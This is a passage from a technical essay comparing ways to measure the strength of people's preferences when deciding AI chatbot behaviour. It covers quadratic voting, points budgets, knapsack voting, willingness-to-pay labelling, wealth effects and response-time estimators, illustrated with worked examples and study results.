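Quadratic voting most clearly affected whether people trusted the distribution of voting power not to produce an unexpected outcome. It raised this rating by 0.48 points (P = 0.013), and equal tokens raised it by 0.40 (P = 0.038). In a second analysis, the two worked especially well together (P = 0.002). The questionnaire had nine questions about the vote and ten about how democratic it was, so a result or two with a P-value near 0.05 could arise by chance, but the combined effect is less likely to be due to chance.

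The evidence that quadratic voting seemed fairer is weaker. Sharma and colleagues write that it reinforced a sense of political equality, but the effect they report, 0.81 points (P < 0.001), comes from giving people equal tokens, whichever voting method they used. In written comments, some Democrats called quadratic voting fair, while some Republicans and independents worried about its complexity. Each person used only one method, so no one could compare the two.

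The researchers also write that quadratic voting gave marginalized participants significantly more influence than a one-person, one-vote system. No group used that system, so the experiment can't test this claim.

A study of this size can show that members of the public can discuss a question about AI behavior and vote on it with credits, and that most find the process acceptable. With about 57 people per voting method, it can reliably detect only differences between the methods of about half a standard deviation or more. To detect a 5-point difference in token shares, the researchers would have needed roughly 400 people in each group. To find out whether the people who cast the most votes had the most to gain or lose, they would also have needed an independent measure of participants' stakes, such as how much they relied on chatbots for political news.

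## Fixed budgets and willingness to pay

Under quadratic voting, each extra vote on a question uses more of a participant's budget than the one before. On simpler ballots, every vote uses the same amount. For example, a participant might divide 100 points among ten proposals, or get one extra vote for the question she cares about most. People understand these ballots quickly, but their votes may not be proportional to their strength of preference. Another approach is to ask people for their *willingness to pay*, the largest sum of money they say they would give to get one option instead of another. Two researchers have used this measure to train chatbots.

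### Dividing 100 points

Suppose a participant has intensities of 3 and 4 on two questions, and each point has the same small chance of changing either result. If she divides 100 points in proportion to her intensities, she puts 43 on the first question and 57 on the second. Leaving out the chance, this split is worth 3 × 43 + 4 × 57 = 357 to her, while putting all 100 on the second question is worth 400. Because every point has the same effect, however many she has already used, she should move all her points to the question she cares about more. Under quadratic voting, the same move would lower the value from about 50 to 40.

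If everyone does this, the totals leave out most of what people care about. In the medical example, suppose each supporter has a stake of 0.2 in the rule and 0.6 in the chatbot's tone, while each opponent has stakes of 0.6 and 0.7. If people divide their points proportionally, the rule gets 1,500 points for and about 1,850 against, so it fails. If they vote strategically, they all put their 100 points on tone, and the rule gets none.

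The temptation is weaker in small groups, where someone who has put enough points on a question to win it gains nothing by adding more. Hortala-Vallve (2006), in *Qualitative Voting*, studied a ballot that lets people divide a fixed number of votes freely among several yes-or-no issues, and found it optimal in a defined sense when there are two voters. A public consultation is much more like a large group.

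Not all real participants behave strategically. In *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens*, Yang, Hausladen and colleagues (2023) asked 180 students in Zurich to vote on 24 projects in a fictional round of participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how a city spends part of its money. With 5 points to distribute, students spread them over 3.5 projects on average, and with 10 points, over 5.2. They said a project's chance of winning hardly affected their votes. However, the researchers paid each student a bonus that grew with the money their chosen projects received, which may have encouraged students to back several.

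In *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, Casella and Sanchez (2017) found more concentration among 313 Californians voting on four state propositions. Participants could cast four ordinary votes, three slightly heavier ones, two heavier still, or a single vote with twice the ordinary weight. Concentrating votes reduced their total weight, as it does under quadratic voting. 40% of participants chose the single vote, although participants' ratings of the propositions implied that only 24% should have.

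Results are hard to interpret when some participants answer honestly and others strategically. If one person puts 57 points on tone and another puts 100, the second may care more about tone relative to other questions, or may just have worked out the best strategy. Nitzan, Paroush and Lampert (1980), in *Preference expression and misrepresentation in points voting schemes*, proposed judging points ballots by how much they let people express and how open they are to misreporting.

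### One extra vote

Concentration does less harm if the ballot asks only which question matters most. *Storable votes* (Casella, 2005) proposes a method for committees that meet regularly, such as the one that sets interest rates for the euro. Each member gets one vote per meeting and can use it or save it for later.

The simplest case has two members and two meetings. At each meeting, a member's strength of preference is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the two members are as likely to agree as to disagree. With ordinary votes, each gets her way 75% of the time, because they agree half the time and a coin toss settles the rest. With storable votes, her best plan is to vote at the first meeting if her strength is above 0.5 and to save the vote otherwise. She then gets her way at that meeting 87.5% of the time when she votes and 62.5% when she doesn't. Her average chance of winning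 is still 75%, but she wins more often when she cares more. Here, storable votes close three-eighths of the gap in utility between ordinary voting and always choosing the option with the higher total utility.

Casella found counterexamples with more members, but expects storable votes to bring gains if the group is large enough, preferences aren't too polarized, or there are enough meetings. In *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006) found that participants departed from the theoretical strategy but cast more votes when they cared more, and that the results were nearly as efficient as the theory predicted.

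In a large electorate, the method reduces to one regular vote on each question plus a single bonus vote. In the medical example, suppose supporters of the rule care more about tone, while opponents care more about the rule. Each side uses its bonus votes on the question it cares about more, so the rule fails by 80 votes to 60. A bonus worth one vote lets a minority win only if it makes up more than a third of voters, so it doesn't protect a smaller group with very high stakes.

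Casella and Sanchez gave 306 other Californians a bonus vote to use on one of the same four propositions. About 74% used it on the proposition they had given the most points when dividing 100 points among the four by importance. The bonus votes didn't change any result. The researchers then simulated 10,000 electorates by resampling the participants, under several assumptions about how people use the bonus. On average, a minority won at least one proposition in 35% of the simulations. The bonus vote achieved 85% of the possible improvement over random decisions, compared with 71% for majority voting, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. When the simulations used people's actual choices, 28% of the simulations with a minority victory had a lower total value than under majority voting.

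Casella and Sanchez measured value by adding everyone's 100 points, which assumes that all participants care equally in total. Casella's two-member example makes a similar assumption by drawing both members' strengths from the same range. These results therefore concern how well people trade one question against another, not whether the method identifies people who care more about everything.

### Choosing options that fit a limit

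In many participatory budgets, residents approve a fixed number of projects without considering the cost. *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting* (Goel, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a budget of 300 dollars and three projects that cost 300, 200 and 100 dollars. Suppose residents like the 300-dollar project best, but would rather have the other two together. If each can approve only one project, they choose the 300-dollar one. In *knapsack voting*, each person chooses a set of projects that fits within the budget, so they can choose the other two.

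When a project can receive part of its funding, each ballot divides the full budget, and the organizer counts votes for each dollar. For example, three people might divide a 10-dollar budget among three projects as 4, 5 and 1; 3, 5 and 2; and 0, 0 and 10. At least two people support the first 3 dollars for the first project, the first 5 for the second and the first 2 for the third. These are the 10 dollars with the most votes, so the projects receive 3, 5 and 2 dollars.

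Goel and colleagues prove that nobody can gain by lying if each person's loss is the number of dollars that go somewhere other than where they wanted. The resulting budget also minimizes the total loss. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) treats this partial-funding case as the clearest formal justification for the method. But this measure of loss gives every misplaced dollar the same weight, whether the person needs a night bus to get home from work or would like new flower beds.

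If some dollars matter more to a person than others, she may gain by not voting for a favorite project that has no chance of winning. Goel and colleagues prove only a weaker property in this case. A person always has a best ballot that includes every project that would win without her vote and that she values at least as much per dollar as another project she votes for.

A consultation on AI behavior could use this format when options compete for something limited. For example, participants could divide a 200-word medical answer among a warning, an explanation and advice on finding a clinic. Their ballots would show how they prefer to use the space, but not how much they would mind if the result went against them.

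### Choosing the best and the worst

In a best-worst choice, the participant doesn't give any numbers. She sees a few options at a time and picks the most and the least important. With four options, these two picks settle five of the six possible comparisons between pairs. The developer often scores each option by subtracting the number of times the participant picked it as least important from the number of times she picked it as most important, then dividing by the number of times she saw it.

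Asking people to pick the best and worst rule in each set prevents them from calling everything important, and it removes differences in how they use a rating scale. Although the scores are numerical, they depend only on how a person ranks the rules if she chooses consistently. A consistent participant who sees every possible set of four from six rules must get scores of 1, 0.4, 0.1, −0.1, −0.4 and −1, from best to worst, whether she barely prefers the first rule to the second or cares about nothing else. Inconsistent choices can reveal something about how strongly she prefers one rule to another, under the same assumptions as the Bradley-Terry model. Even then, someone who cares deeply about all six rules and someone who hardly cares about any can get identical scores.

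### Ease of use and accuracy

The two main experiments on ballots for participatory budgeting had different results for ballots that ask voters to divide points among projects. In *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World* (Fairstein, Benadè and Gal, 2023), more than 1,800 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk each used one of six ballots to choose among 10 or 20 projects. Those who divided 100 points took longer to vote than people using most other ballots, and were the least likely to answer questions correctly about the vote they had just cast. They found points fairly easy to use, but people who approved up to a fixed number of projects were more likely to feel that their ballot captured their preferences. *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (2023) notes that the approval ballot's lead was not large.

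In contrast, the Zurich students preferred detailed ballots. Yang and colleagues had each student use six types of ballot. Students most often recommended either ranking five projects or dividing 10 points among five projects they had already picked. They rated dividing 5 points among all 24 projects as the hardest task. Approving any number of projects was the easiest, but students recommended it least and often complained that it didn't let them show their priorities.

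The experiments' designs may explain why their results disagree. People who see only one type of ballot can't compare it with a more detailed one. Dividing 10 points among five chosen projects is also much less work than dividing 100 among 20. A developer with a long list of proposed rules could therefore ask participants to pick a few and divide points among those. Neither experiment compared points with an independent measure of how much people cared, so they show which ballots people can use and like, but not which ones measure strength of preference accurately.

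Knapsack voting takes about as long as approving projects. In Boston's 2015 vote on 10 projects, Goel and colleagues recorded median times of 70 seconds for a knapsack ballot and 61 seconds for approving four projects. Those voters already knew the projects from filling out the approval ballot first. In 2016, when the knapsack ballot came first, its median time was 86 seconds.

Goel and colleagues also asked some voters which of two projects gave more benefit per dollar. They scored the projects that won under each voting method by the share of these comparisons that agreed with the outcome minus the share that disagreed. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, knapsack voting scored 0.40 and approval voting scored 0.30. In Boston, the scores were 0.26 and 0.20, a difference that could be due to chance. The benefit-per-dollar question favors knapsack voting, which makes people think about costs. Also,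 only 30% of Cambridge voters and 7% of Boston voters completed the optional knapsack ballot.

### Why comparisons within prompts can't identify the best model

A developer usually has to choose between whole models, each better on some prompts and worse on others. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that comparisons of responses to the same prompt can't always show which model is best, even if one person makes all the comparisons.

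They assume that this person has consistent preferences over models, of the kind von Neumann and Morgenstern described for gambles. A model's value is then the sum of the values of its responses across prompts. The developer can choose only from certain models, such as those that training can produce. They prove that no method can always pick the most preferred of these models if its only data are choices between responses to the same prompt.

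The proof needs only two prompts and two models. Suppose the first prompt asks about a dangerous drug interaction and the second asks for a birthday poem. Model 1 gives the better answer about the drugs, and Model 2 writes the better poem. Consider two possible sets of preferences:

| Preferences | Gain from Model 1's drug answer | Gain from Model 2's poem | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 10 | 1 | Model 1 |
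| Second set | 1 | 10 | Model 2 |

Someone with either set of preferences would choose Model 1's drug answer and Model 2's poem, so the data are the same. A method that uses only these data must pick the same model in both cases, and it will be wrong in one of them. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help.

The developer wouldn't face this problem if it could build a model that gave the better response in both cases. Whitfill and Slocum argue that training involves trade-offs. They trained a model on ordinary comparisons and tracked 100 examples it hadn't trained on. The model fitted 27% of these less well than before training. This shows that training can make some cases worse while improving others, though better training might avoid some of the losses.

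Ordinal questions can still help, consistent with the theorem, if they compare improvements across prompts. In the example, a developer could ask the person whether she would rather have the better drug answer or the better poem, and her answer would settle the matter. Measuring willingness to pay can provide such information for thousands of prompts without asking about every pair of improvements.

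Whitfill and Slocum also doubt that the Bradley-Terry formula can recover strength from how consistently people choose. Nearly everyone would choose a response without an obvious spelling mistake over one with it, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice, so the formula would treat the two improvements as about equally large. Most datasets also have only one choice for each pair of responses, so the developer can't measure this consistency.

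### Training on sums of money

Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 willingness-to-pay judgments on pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. The five labelers they hired, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, each chose the better response and entered the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. The labelers reported that this took 6% to 10% longer than only choosing the better response.

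For each judgment, let $w$ be the stated sum and $d$ the difference between the two responses' scores. Training minimizes the total of

$$(d - w)^2$$

Unlike the losses for strength labels, this loss sets a target for the gap. If $w$ is 2, the loss is 0 for a gap of 2, 1 for a gap of 1, and 9 for a gap of 5.

When people disagree, the best-fitting gap is the average of their answers. If the sixty supporters of the medical rule enter 0.2 and the forty opponents enter −0.6, the fitted gap is −0.12, which is the rule's effect on average utility. Ordinary training on the same people's choices puts the rule-following response 0.41 ahead. But a single supporter could make the average positive by entering 20 instead of 0.2.

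Whitfill and Slocum prove that this method always finds the most preferred model when the data are complete. They assume that people answer truthfully and that each extra dollar is worth the same to a person however much they have already spent.

### How well the method worked

The most informative experiment tested whether the sums people stated predicted which model they preferred overall. The two models differed on only three prompts, so labelers could judge each one as a whole. In 90.3% of 401 trials, training on the sums favored a model that the labeler liked at least as well as the other, compared with 83.3% for ordinary training on choices.

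The methods disagreed in 48 trials. The percentages imply that the labeler had no preference in 12 of these, while the sums led to the better model in 32 and the choices did in 4. This is good evidence that the sums show how a person weighs one prompt against another. But the researchers tried several versions of the experiment and expanded one that looked promising, which may exaggerate the sums' advantage.

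Another experiment used a reward model in place of people, so the training data included the exact strength of each preference. Training on these strengths produced average scores 50% higher than training on choices alone. People's answers are noisier, so developers should not expect the same gain from human data.

Whitfill and Slocum also trained a chatbot on the real judgments. The table compares it with one trained on choices. The first five rows show how often each model came to favor the preferred response over the other, relative to the model it started from:

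| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on sums |
|---|---|---|
| All test comparisons | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Improvements in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Improvements in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard contests won against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The model trained on sums was right about as often overall, but it did better where people would pay more and worse on style. This is the expected result if the method prioritizes larger improvements. Its advantage on Arena-Hard is 55% in relative terms but only 2.1 percentage points, and the researchers give no margin of error.

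The results also depended heavily on a setting, $\beta$, that affects how far training moves the model from its starting point. With the strongest restraint tested, the result weighted by willingness to pay was 28.2% for sums and 22.8% for choices, both worse than a coin flip. With the weakest, the figures were 75.6% and 47.2%. Sums did better each time, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

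### What the payments measure

Whitfill and Slocum's theorem and experiments concern one developer's preferences, and they say they aren't trying to combine the preferences of many people. Five paid labelers can help a developer estimate which errors are serious, but they can't represent a public that disagrees about how a chatbot should behave. The labelers agreed about 67% of the time on a small set of shared examples.

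The payments were hypothetical, but Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research suggesting that hypothetical and real payments usually don't differ greatly. If everyone overstated every sum by the same factor, the developer would still learn how improvements compare. Uneven exaggeration would distort the comparison, for example if people promised generous sums for socially approved causes but answered realistically about tone. In a public consultation, people might also exaggerate to influence the result.

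The paper is inconsistent about whether labelers had a fixed budget. In its opening diagram, labelers pay out of a fixed total across all prompts. In its account of the instructions, they enter the most they would be happy to spend, with no mention of a fixed total. The conclusion lists willingness to pay with a fixed budget as an idea for future work. The labelers probably had no budget, so offering a large sum on one prompt didn't reduce what they could offer on another. Instead of using dollars, some labelers compared each improvement with a reference improvement worth 1.

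Whitfill and Slocum put the labelers on a common scale by dividing each person's values by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary. This works much like the equal-variance rule that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favor, and it is also a decision about fairness. It can hide real differences between conversations, because each conversation in the training data had only one labeler. Someone who happened to see more dangerous errors would have larger values, and the rescaling would shrink them.

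### Why wealth distorts the comparison

Money is an imperfect common unit for strength of preference because a dollar isn't worth the same to everyone, even though it buys the same things. Pivato (2011) shows this in *A fair pivotal mechanism for nonpecuniary public goods* with an auction-like method in which people bid on public decisions and the option with the highest total wins. Each person's best bid is their gain in utility divided by the utility of an extra dollar to them. A rich person usually gives up less utility by spending a dollar, so the same gain leads to a larger bid.

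In the medical example, suppose a dollar is worth 0.002 in utility to each supporter, so a gain of 0.2 is worth 100 dollars. If a dollar is worth the same to the opponents, they would each pay up to 300 dollars to avoid a loss of 0.6. If they are poorer and a dollar is worth four times as much to them, they would each pay only up to 75 dollars.

The table compares these sums with equal budgets of 100 tokens. It assumes that people divide their tokens between the rule and the chatbot's tone in proportion to how much they care, and that each supporter has a stake of 0.4 in tone:

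| Unit | Each supporter | Each opponent | Total for | Total against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0.2 | 0.6 | 12 | 24 | Fails |
| Dollars, equally valuable to both groups | 100 | 300 | 6,000 | 12,000 | Fails |
| Dollars, worth four times as much to opponents | 100 | 75 | 6,000 | 3,000 | Passes |
| Tokens, if opponents' stake in tone is 0.4 | 33 | 60 | 2,000 | 2,400 | Fails |
| Tokens, if opponents' stake in tone is 1.2 | 33 | 33 | 2,000 | 1,333 | Passes |

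Measuring preferences in dollars gives the wrong result once a dollar is worth more than twice as much to the opponents as to the supporters. Pivato notes that the highest-earning 10% of Americans received nearly half of all income in 2007, so if people bid in proportion to their incomes in a national vote, this group could effectively control the outcome.

Giving everyone the same number of tokens removes the direct advantage of wealth, because being poor lowers all of a person's bids by the same factor but doesn't change how she divides her tokens. Dividing each person's stated sums by the standard deviation of those sums also removes this advantage. But both methods, like equal credits in quadratic voting, also remove real differences in how much people care overall, which is why the rule passes in the last row of the table.

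Pivato doubts that anyone can separate the reasons for a large bid. A person may bid more because she is rich, because she cares little about what else the money could buy, or because she has a strong preference about the decision. He considers only the advantage from wealth unfair. He proposes dividing voters into groups by wealth and charging each group different fees, adjusted over a series of votes until all groups have the same average influence. People who care more can still have more influence within their group.

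A developer could borrow this idea in a survey by dividing each person's stated sums by the average for their income group. Unlike equal tokens, this would preserve differences between people with similar incomes. People could still exaggerate, since they wouldn't pay the sums they state. The adjustment also relies on Pivato's assumption that rich and poor people have equally strong preferences on average. If poorer people depend more on chatbots because they lack doctors, lawyers or tutors, the adjustment would hide their larger stakes.

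## Estimating strength from response times

Ratings and stated sums of money take extra effort to give, and people can exaggerate them. A developer could instead record how long each participant takes to choose, which a website can do easily. People usually choose faster when they clearly prefer one option. Under certain assumptions, including an interpersonal comparison, these times reveal a population's average preference even if each anonymous person answers only once, which choices alone can't do.

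### Strong preferences and fast choices

*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) reviews the evidence that people answer easier questions faster. Psychologists have found this even when people only say which of two numbers is larger. It also holds for matters of taste, such as favorite colors, and for choices between risky options or between sooner and later rewards. People therefore spend the most time on the choices that matter least to them, probably because it takes longer to discover that two options are nearly equal than to recognize a clear preference.

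Alós-Ferrer and colleagues derive a test from this pattern that needs few assumptions. It assumes that people with larger utility differences answer faster, and that the same curve relates the two for everyone, but the developer doesn't need to know the curve's shape. To apply the test to a population, the developer counts how many people have chosen each option by each response time. If one option leads or ties at every response time, its average utility is at least as high as the other's. This is because the count starts with the people who have the strongest preferences and gradually adds those with weaker ones, so an option that never falls behind has at least as many supporters as opponents above every level of strength.

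In the medical example, if nobody makes mistakes, the forty opponents answer first because they have more at stake. Answers from the sixty supporters outnumber theirs only later. The rule wins 60 to 40 but trails at the start, so the test doesn't show that it raises average utility. If the stakes are swapped, the rule leads throughout and passes the test.

### The drift-diffusion model

To estimate the size of the average preference, a developer needs a more specific model. Psychologists and neuroscientists often use the *drift-diffusion model*, which describes a choice between A and B as a gradual build-up of noisy evidence:

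1. The person starts with a tally of zero.
2. The tally moves at an average rate $v$, the person's utility for A minus their utility for B. Random noise also pushes it up and down.
3. The person chooses A if the tally reaches a threshold $b$, and B if it reaches $-b$. The response time is how long this takes.

A higher threshold represents more caution, which makes people slower but more consistent. If the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, the model gives

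$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2bv}} \qquad \text{mean time} = \frac{b\tanh(bv)}{v}$$

Here $\tanh$ is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a sharpness of $2b$, so ignoring the times leaves the model that developers already use. The earlier example with a sharpness of 5 corresponds to a threshold of 2.5:

| Person | Utility difference | Chance of choosing the rule | Mean time |
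|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | 0.2 | 73% | 5.8 |
| Opponent | −0.6 | 5% | 3.8 |
| Indifferent person | 0 | 50% | 6.3 |

Response times add the most information when preferences are strong. If a person's utility difference grows from 0.6 to 1, the chance that they pick their preferred option rises only from 95% to 99%, but their mean response time falls by about a third. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, generalize this result to utilities that are weighted sums of features. They prove that the error of estimates based only on choices grows exponentially with the strength of preferences, but much more slowly if the developer also uses response times. This partly answers Whitfill and Slocum's objection that choices can't distinguish a spelling mistake from dangerous advice because nearly everyone avoids both.

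### Recovering the average from one answer each

If everyone has the same preference, its strength can be estimated by coding each choice as 1 or −1, dividing the average choice by the mean response time and multiplying by the threshold. For the supporters alone, this gives 0.46 / 5.8 × 2.5, or about 0.2.

This calculation fails when people differ. For all hundred people, it gives −0.04 instead of −0.12, because people with weak preferences take longer and so count for more. At a sharpness of 25 it gives +0.05, which has the wrong sign. Because the mean time is always positive, the result always has the same sign as a simple count.

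Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, solve the problem by weighting each choice by its own response time before averaging. If $z_i$ is person $i$'s choice (1 or −1) and $t_i$ is their time, the estimate of the average utility difference is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\,w_b(t_i)$$

The weight depends on the time and the threshold:

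$$w_b(t) = \frac{\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\left(\frac{c_k^2}{t}-1\right)e^{-c_k^2/(2t)}}{\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(-1)^k c_k\,e^{-c_k^2/(2t)}} \qquad \text{where } c_k = (2k+1)b$$

For fast answers this is close to $b/t - 1/b$. With a threshold of 2.5, the weights fall steeply:

| Response time | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2.10 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The formula ensures that a person's weighted choice equals their utility difference on average, whatever that difference is. A supporter's choice averages 0.46 and their weight averages 0.43, for a product of 0.2. An opponent's choice averages −0.91 and their weight averages 0.66, for a product of −0.6. The average over everyone is −0.12, which is correct. It is still −0.12 at a sharpness of 25, where 60% of choices favor the rule.

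A single weighted answer is weak evidence of how strongly a person feels, since a mild supporter can answer quickly by chance. These errors cancel out only across many people.

The developer also has to estimate the threshold. Very fast answers happen mostly by luck, when the noise carries the tally straight to one side, so their rarity shows how far away the threshold is. Echenique and colleagues average $e^{-\lambda t_i}$ over all participants, with a large $\lambda$ that makes slow answers negligible. If $\hat{L}(\lambda)$ is this average, the estimated threshold is

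$$\hat{b} = \frac{\ln \hat{L}(\lambda) - \ln \hat{L}(4\lambda)}{\sqrt{2\lambda}}$$

They prove that the estimates of the threshold and the average preference approach the true values as the number of participants grows. The method also works for many options if utilities are weighted sums of features. The developer then fits the weighted choices to the differences in features to get the population's average weights. The method has a distortion of 1 in the limit and lets people differ in how much they care overall, whereas Ge and colleagues' method for one comparison per person had to assume that everyone cares equally.

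### Tests on simulated and real choices

Echenique and colleagues first used the model to simulate choices and response times, with a threshold of 1.25 and several distributions of preferences. As the number of simulated answers grew to 10 million, the error of their method kept shrinking, while the error of an estimate based only on choices stopped improving. In one case, people's utility differences were spread evenly from −0.25 to 0.75, and the choice-only estimate settled at about 0.22, a modest error compared with the true average of 0.25. These simulations show that the method works when the model's assumptions hold, but they don't test whether those assumptions hold for real people.

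The researchers then used a public dataset in which 98 people made 13,793 choices between a smaller sum today and 10 dollars after a delay of one day to one year. They estimated each person's preferences from their own choices and used the average as the target. They then sampled up to 5,000 choices, ignored who had made them, and used them to estimate the target's direction, meaning the relative weight people put on money and delay. The cosine similarity between the estimate and the target, which is 1 for a perfect match, reached about 0.998 with response times and 0.993 to 0.994 without. These values correspond to angular errors of roughly 4 and 6.5 degrees.

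This is good evidence that response times contain information about preferences, though choices alone did almost as well. It doesn't test whether the method compares people correctly, because the researchers built the target by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to each person's choices, which already treats a more consistent person as one who cares more.

The researchers did not test the method on judgments of AI responses, and they note that standard datasets for training AI don't include response times.

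### One threshold for everyone

The method lets people differ in their preferences but assumes they all share one threshold. Echenique and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to assuming the same sharpness for everyone in the Bradley-Terry formula. They present response times as the measurement that makes utilities comparable between people. But a four-second response can indicate the same strength of preference in two people only if they are equally cautious, which the method assumes rather than measures.

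Suppose the opponents of the medical rule are more careful than its supporters and have a threshold of 5 instead of 2.5. They take 8.3 units of time on average, longer than the supporters' 5.8, although they care three times as much. In an appendix, Echenique and colleagues prove that when thresholds vary, the basic form of their threshold estimate approaches the lowest threshold in the population, here 2.5. Using that value, the method would estimate each opponent's loss at about 0.1 instead of 0.6, and the rule would appear to raise average utility by about 0.08. A simple count would have given the right answer, since only 44% of the choices favor the rule.

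The estimate approaches the lowest threshold, so in a large enough sample a small group of careless participants can distort everyone's weights. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that unobserved differences do harm, but say the threshold estimate stays roughly right if all thresholds lie in a narrow range. They suggest estimating a separate threshold for each group the developer can identify, such as people who used the same interface. This helps with differences in caution between groups but not within them.

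A developer with many timed answers from each person could estimate individual thresholds, but they would still need an assumption to compare people. If one person's utility differences, threshold and noise all tripled, their choices and times would stay the same. The model rules this out by setting everyone's noise to 1. List's imagined investigator, who could measure every visible reaction, faced the same problem.

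Other methods make stronger assumptions. Sawarni and colleagues write that the threshold depends on the person and the task, but treat it as known and set it to 1 in their main analysis. They also assume everyone has the same reward function. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) allows for different types of people but fixes the thresholds at ½ and −½ for all of them.

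### Comparing times only within groups

To avoid comparing response times between people, *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) sorts comparisons into groups in which a given time should indicate roughly the same strength of preference, such as comparisons of similar length by the same annotator. Within each group, it ranks the comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains a reward model to give faster choices larger score gaps.

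For a group of two, let $d_1$ be the gap between the chosen and rejected responses in the faster comparison, and $d_2$ the gap in the slower one. The loss is

$$L = -\ln\frac{e^{d_1}}{e^{d_1}+e^{d_2}+1} - \ln\frac{e^{d_2}}{e^{d_2}+1}$$

The loss is 0.72 if the faster choice has a gap of 2 and the slower choice has a gap of 1. If the gaps are swapped, the loss is 1.53. When a group has only one comparison, the method is the same as ordinary Bradley-Terry training.

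Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data, with five groups that answered at very different speeds. The method matched ordinary training, which doesn't use response times, with only 61% to 83% as much data. When the simulated times came from a drift-diffusion model, the correlation between the learned and true sizes of utility differences was 0.56, compared with 0.50 for ordinary training. The correlation fell to 0.33 when the researchers ranked all the times together, ignoring the groups, which was worse than not using times at all.

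The results were less encouraging for MultiPref, a dataset of AI responses that does record how long annotators spent. In it, 227 annotators judged 10,461 pairs of responses, with four judgments per pair. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on one judgment per pair, ranked by different signals of strength. The table shows their scores on RewardBench and its successor, RewardBench 2:

| Signal used to rank comparisons | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
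|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 78.4 | 52.6 |
| Random order | 76.3 | 47.7 |
| Response time | 74.0 | 47.2 |
| Annotator's label, "slight" or "clear" | 79.2 | 53.2 |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 80.0 | 55.6 |

Response times were no more useful than a random order, probably because they covered much more than the choice. In that time, annotators also rated helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, labeled the strength of their preference and wrote justifications. For a typical annotator, time correlated at 0.47 with the length of the text but only −0.08 with agreement among annotators.

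However, agreement is a questionable standard for judging response times, because people often disagree most about the questions that matter most to them. The scores show that times recorded this way don't help a reward model recognize good answers, but they don't show whether times could reveal who has more at stake in a contested question.

Ranking response times within each person would remove differences in how much people care overall, even if the times were accurate. Equal credits have the same effect in quadratic voting. If each person gives only one answer, the method becomes an ordinary vote.

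### Reading, distraction and familiarity

Response times include reading time, which is a serious problem when people compare two long AI responses. Echenique and colleagues show that even a constant delay ruins their threshold estimate, because it makes very fast answers impossible. Their correction estimates the delay and subtracts it, but this works only if the delay is the same for everyone. In a consultation, the delay would vary with the text and with how well each person reads the language. Starting the clock after people finish reading wouldn't solve this, because many decide while they read. The problem would be smaller with one-line rules like the statements on Polis.

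The weights fall so steeply with response time that if a participant stops to answer the phone, her answer counts for almost nothing. With a threshold of 2.5, an answer after 8 units of time counts about a hundredth as much as one after 1 unit.

Familiarity with a question can also distort these estimates. A doctor who settled her view of the medical rule years ago may answer at once even though she has little at stake, while someone without a doctor may need time to imagine relying on a chatbot. Kaufmann and colleagues also list fatigue, boredom and caution as influences on response times. They cite research suggesting that people sometimes answer slowly because they are thinking carefully about conflicting options that they value highly. A participant torn over how a chatbot should respond to a hint of suicide would be slow for this reason, and the drift-diffusion model would estimate that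 she is nearly indifferent.

### Whether participants could game the signal

Kaufmann and colleagues cite research suggesting that people sometimes change how fast they respond in order to influence others. A participant who knows that fast answers count for more can increase their influence by clicking quickly. Suppose the average answer in the medical example takes ten seconds. A supporter who clicks after one second gets a weight of about 4.6, although their real stake is 0.2. If the threshold stays at its true value, three such supporters are enough to make the rule appear beneficial, compared with 16 when using importance ratings from −10 to 10.

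The developer could discard answers below a minimum time, but participants who learned the limit could click just after it. Not telling participants that their answers are timed would remove the incentive to do this, but they then wouldn't know what determined their influence, which is hard to defend in a public consultation.

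## Choosing a method and checking that the result holds

Each way of measuring strength of preference compares people differently, so different methods can produce different winners from the same people's preferences. Suppose a developer can adopt only one of three rules for a chatbot, and five people value them differently. Three people value rules A, B and C at 3, 2 and 0, and the other two value them at 0, 6 and 10, where 0 means the rule is no better than having no rule.

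### Five people and three winners

The table shows what each person contributes under five methods:

| Method | Each of the three (A, B, C) | Each of the two (A, B, C) | Totals (A, B, C) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 3, 0, 2 | A |
| Linear budget of 100 points | 100, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 100 | 300, 0, 200 | A |
| Ratings rescaled from 0 to 1 | 1, 0.67, 0 | 0, 0.6, 1 | 3.0, 3.2, 2.0 | B |
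| Quadratic voting, 100 credits | 8.32, 5.55, 0 | 0, 5.14, 8.57 | 25.0, 26.9, 17.1 | B |
| Raw sum | 3, 2, 0 | 0, 6, 10 | 9, 18, 20 | C |

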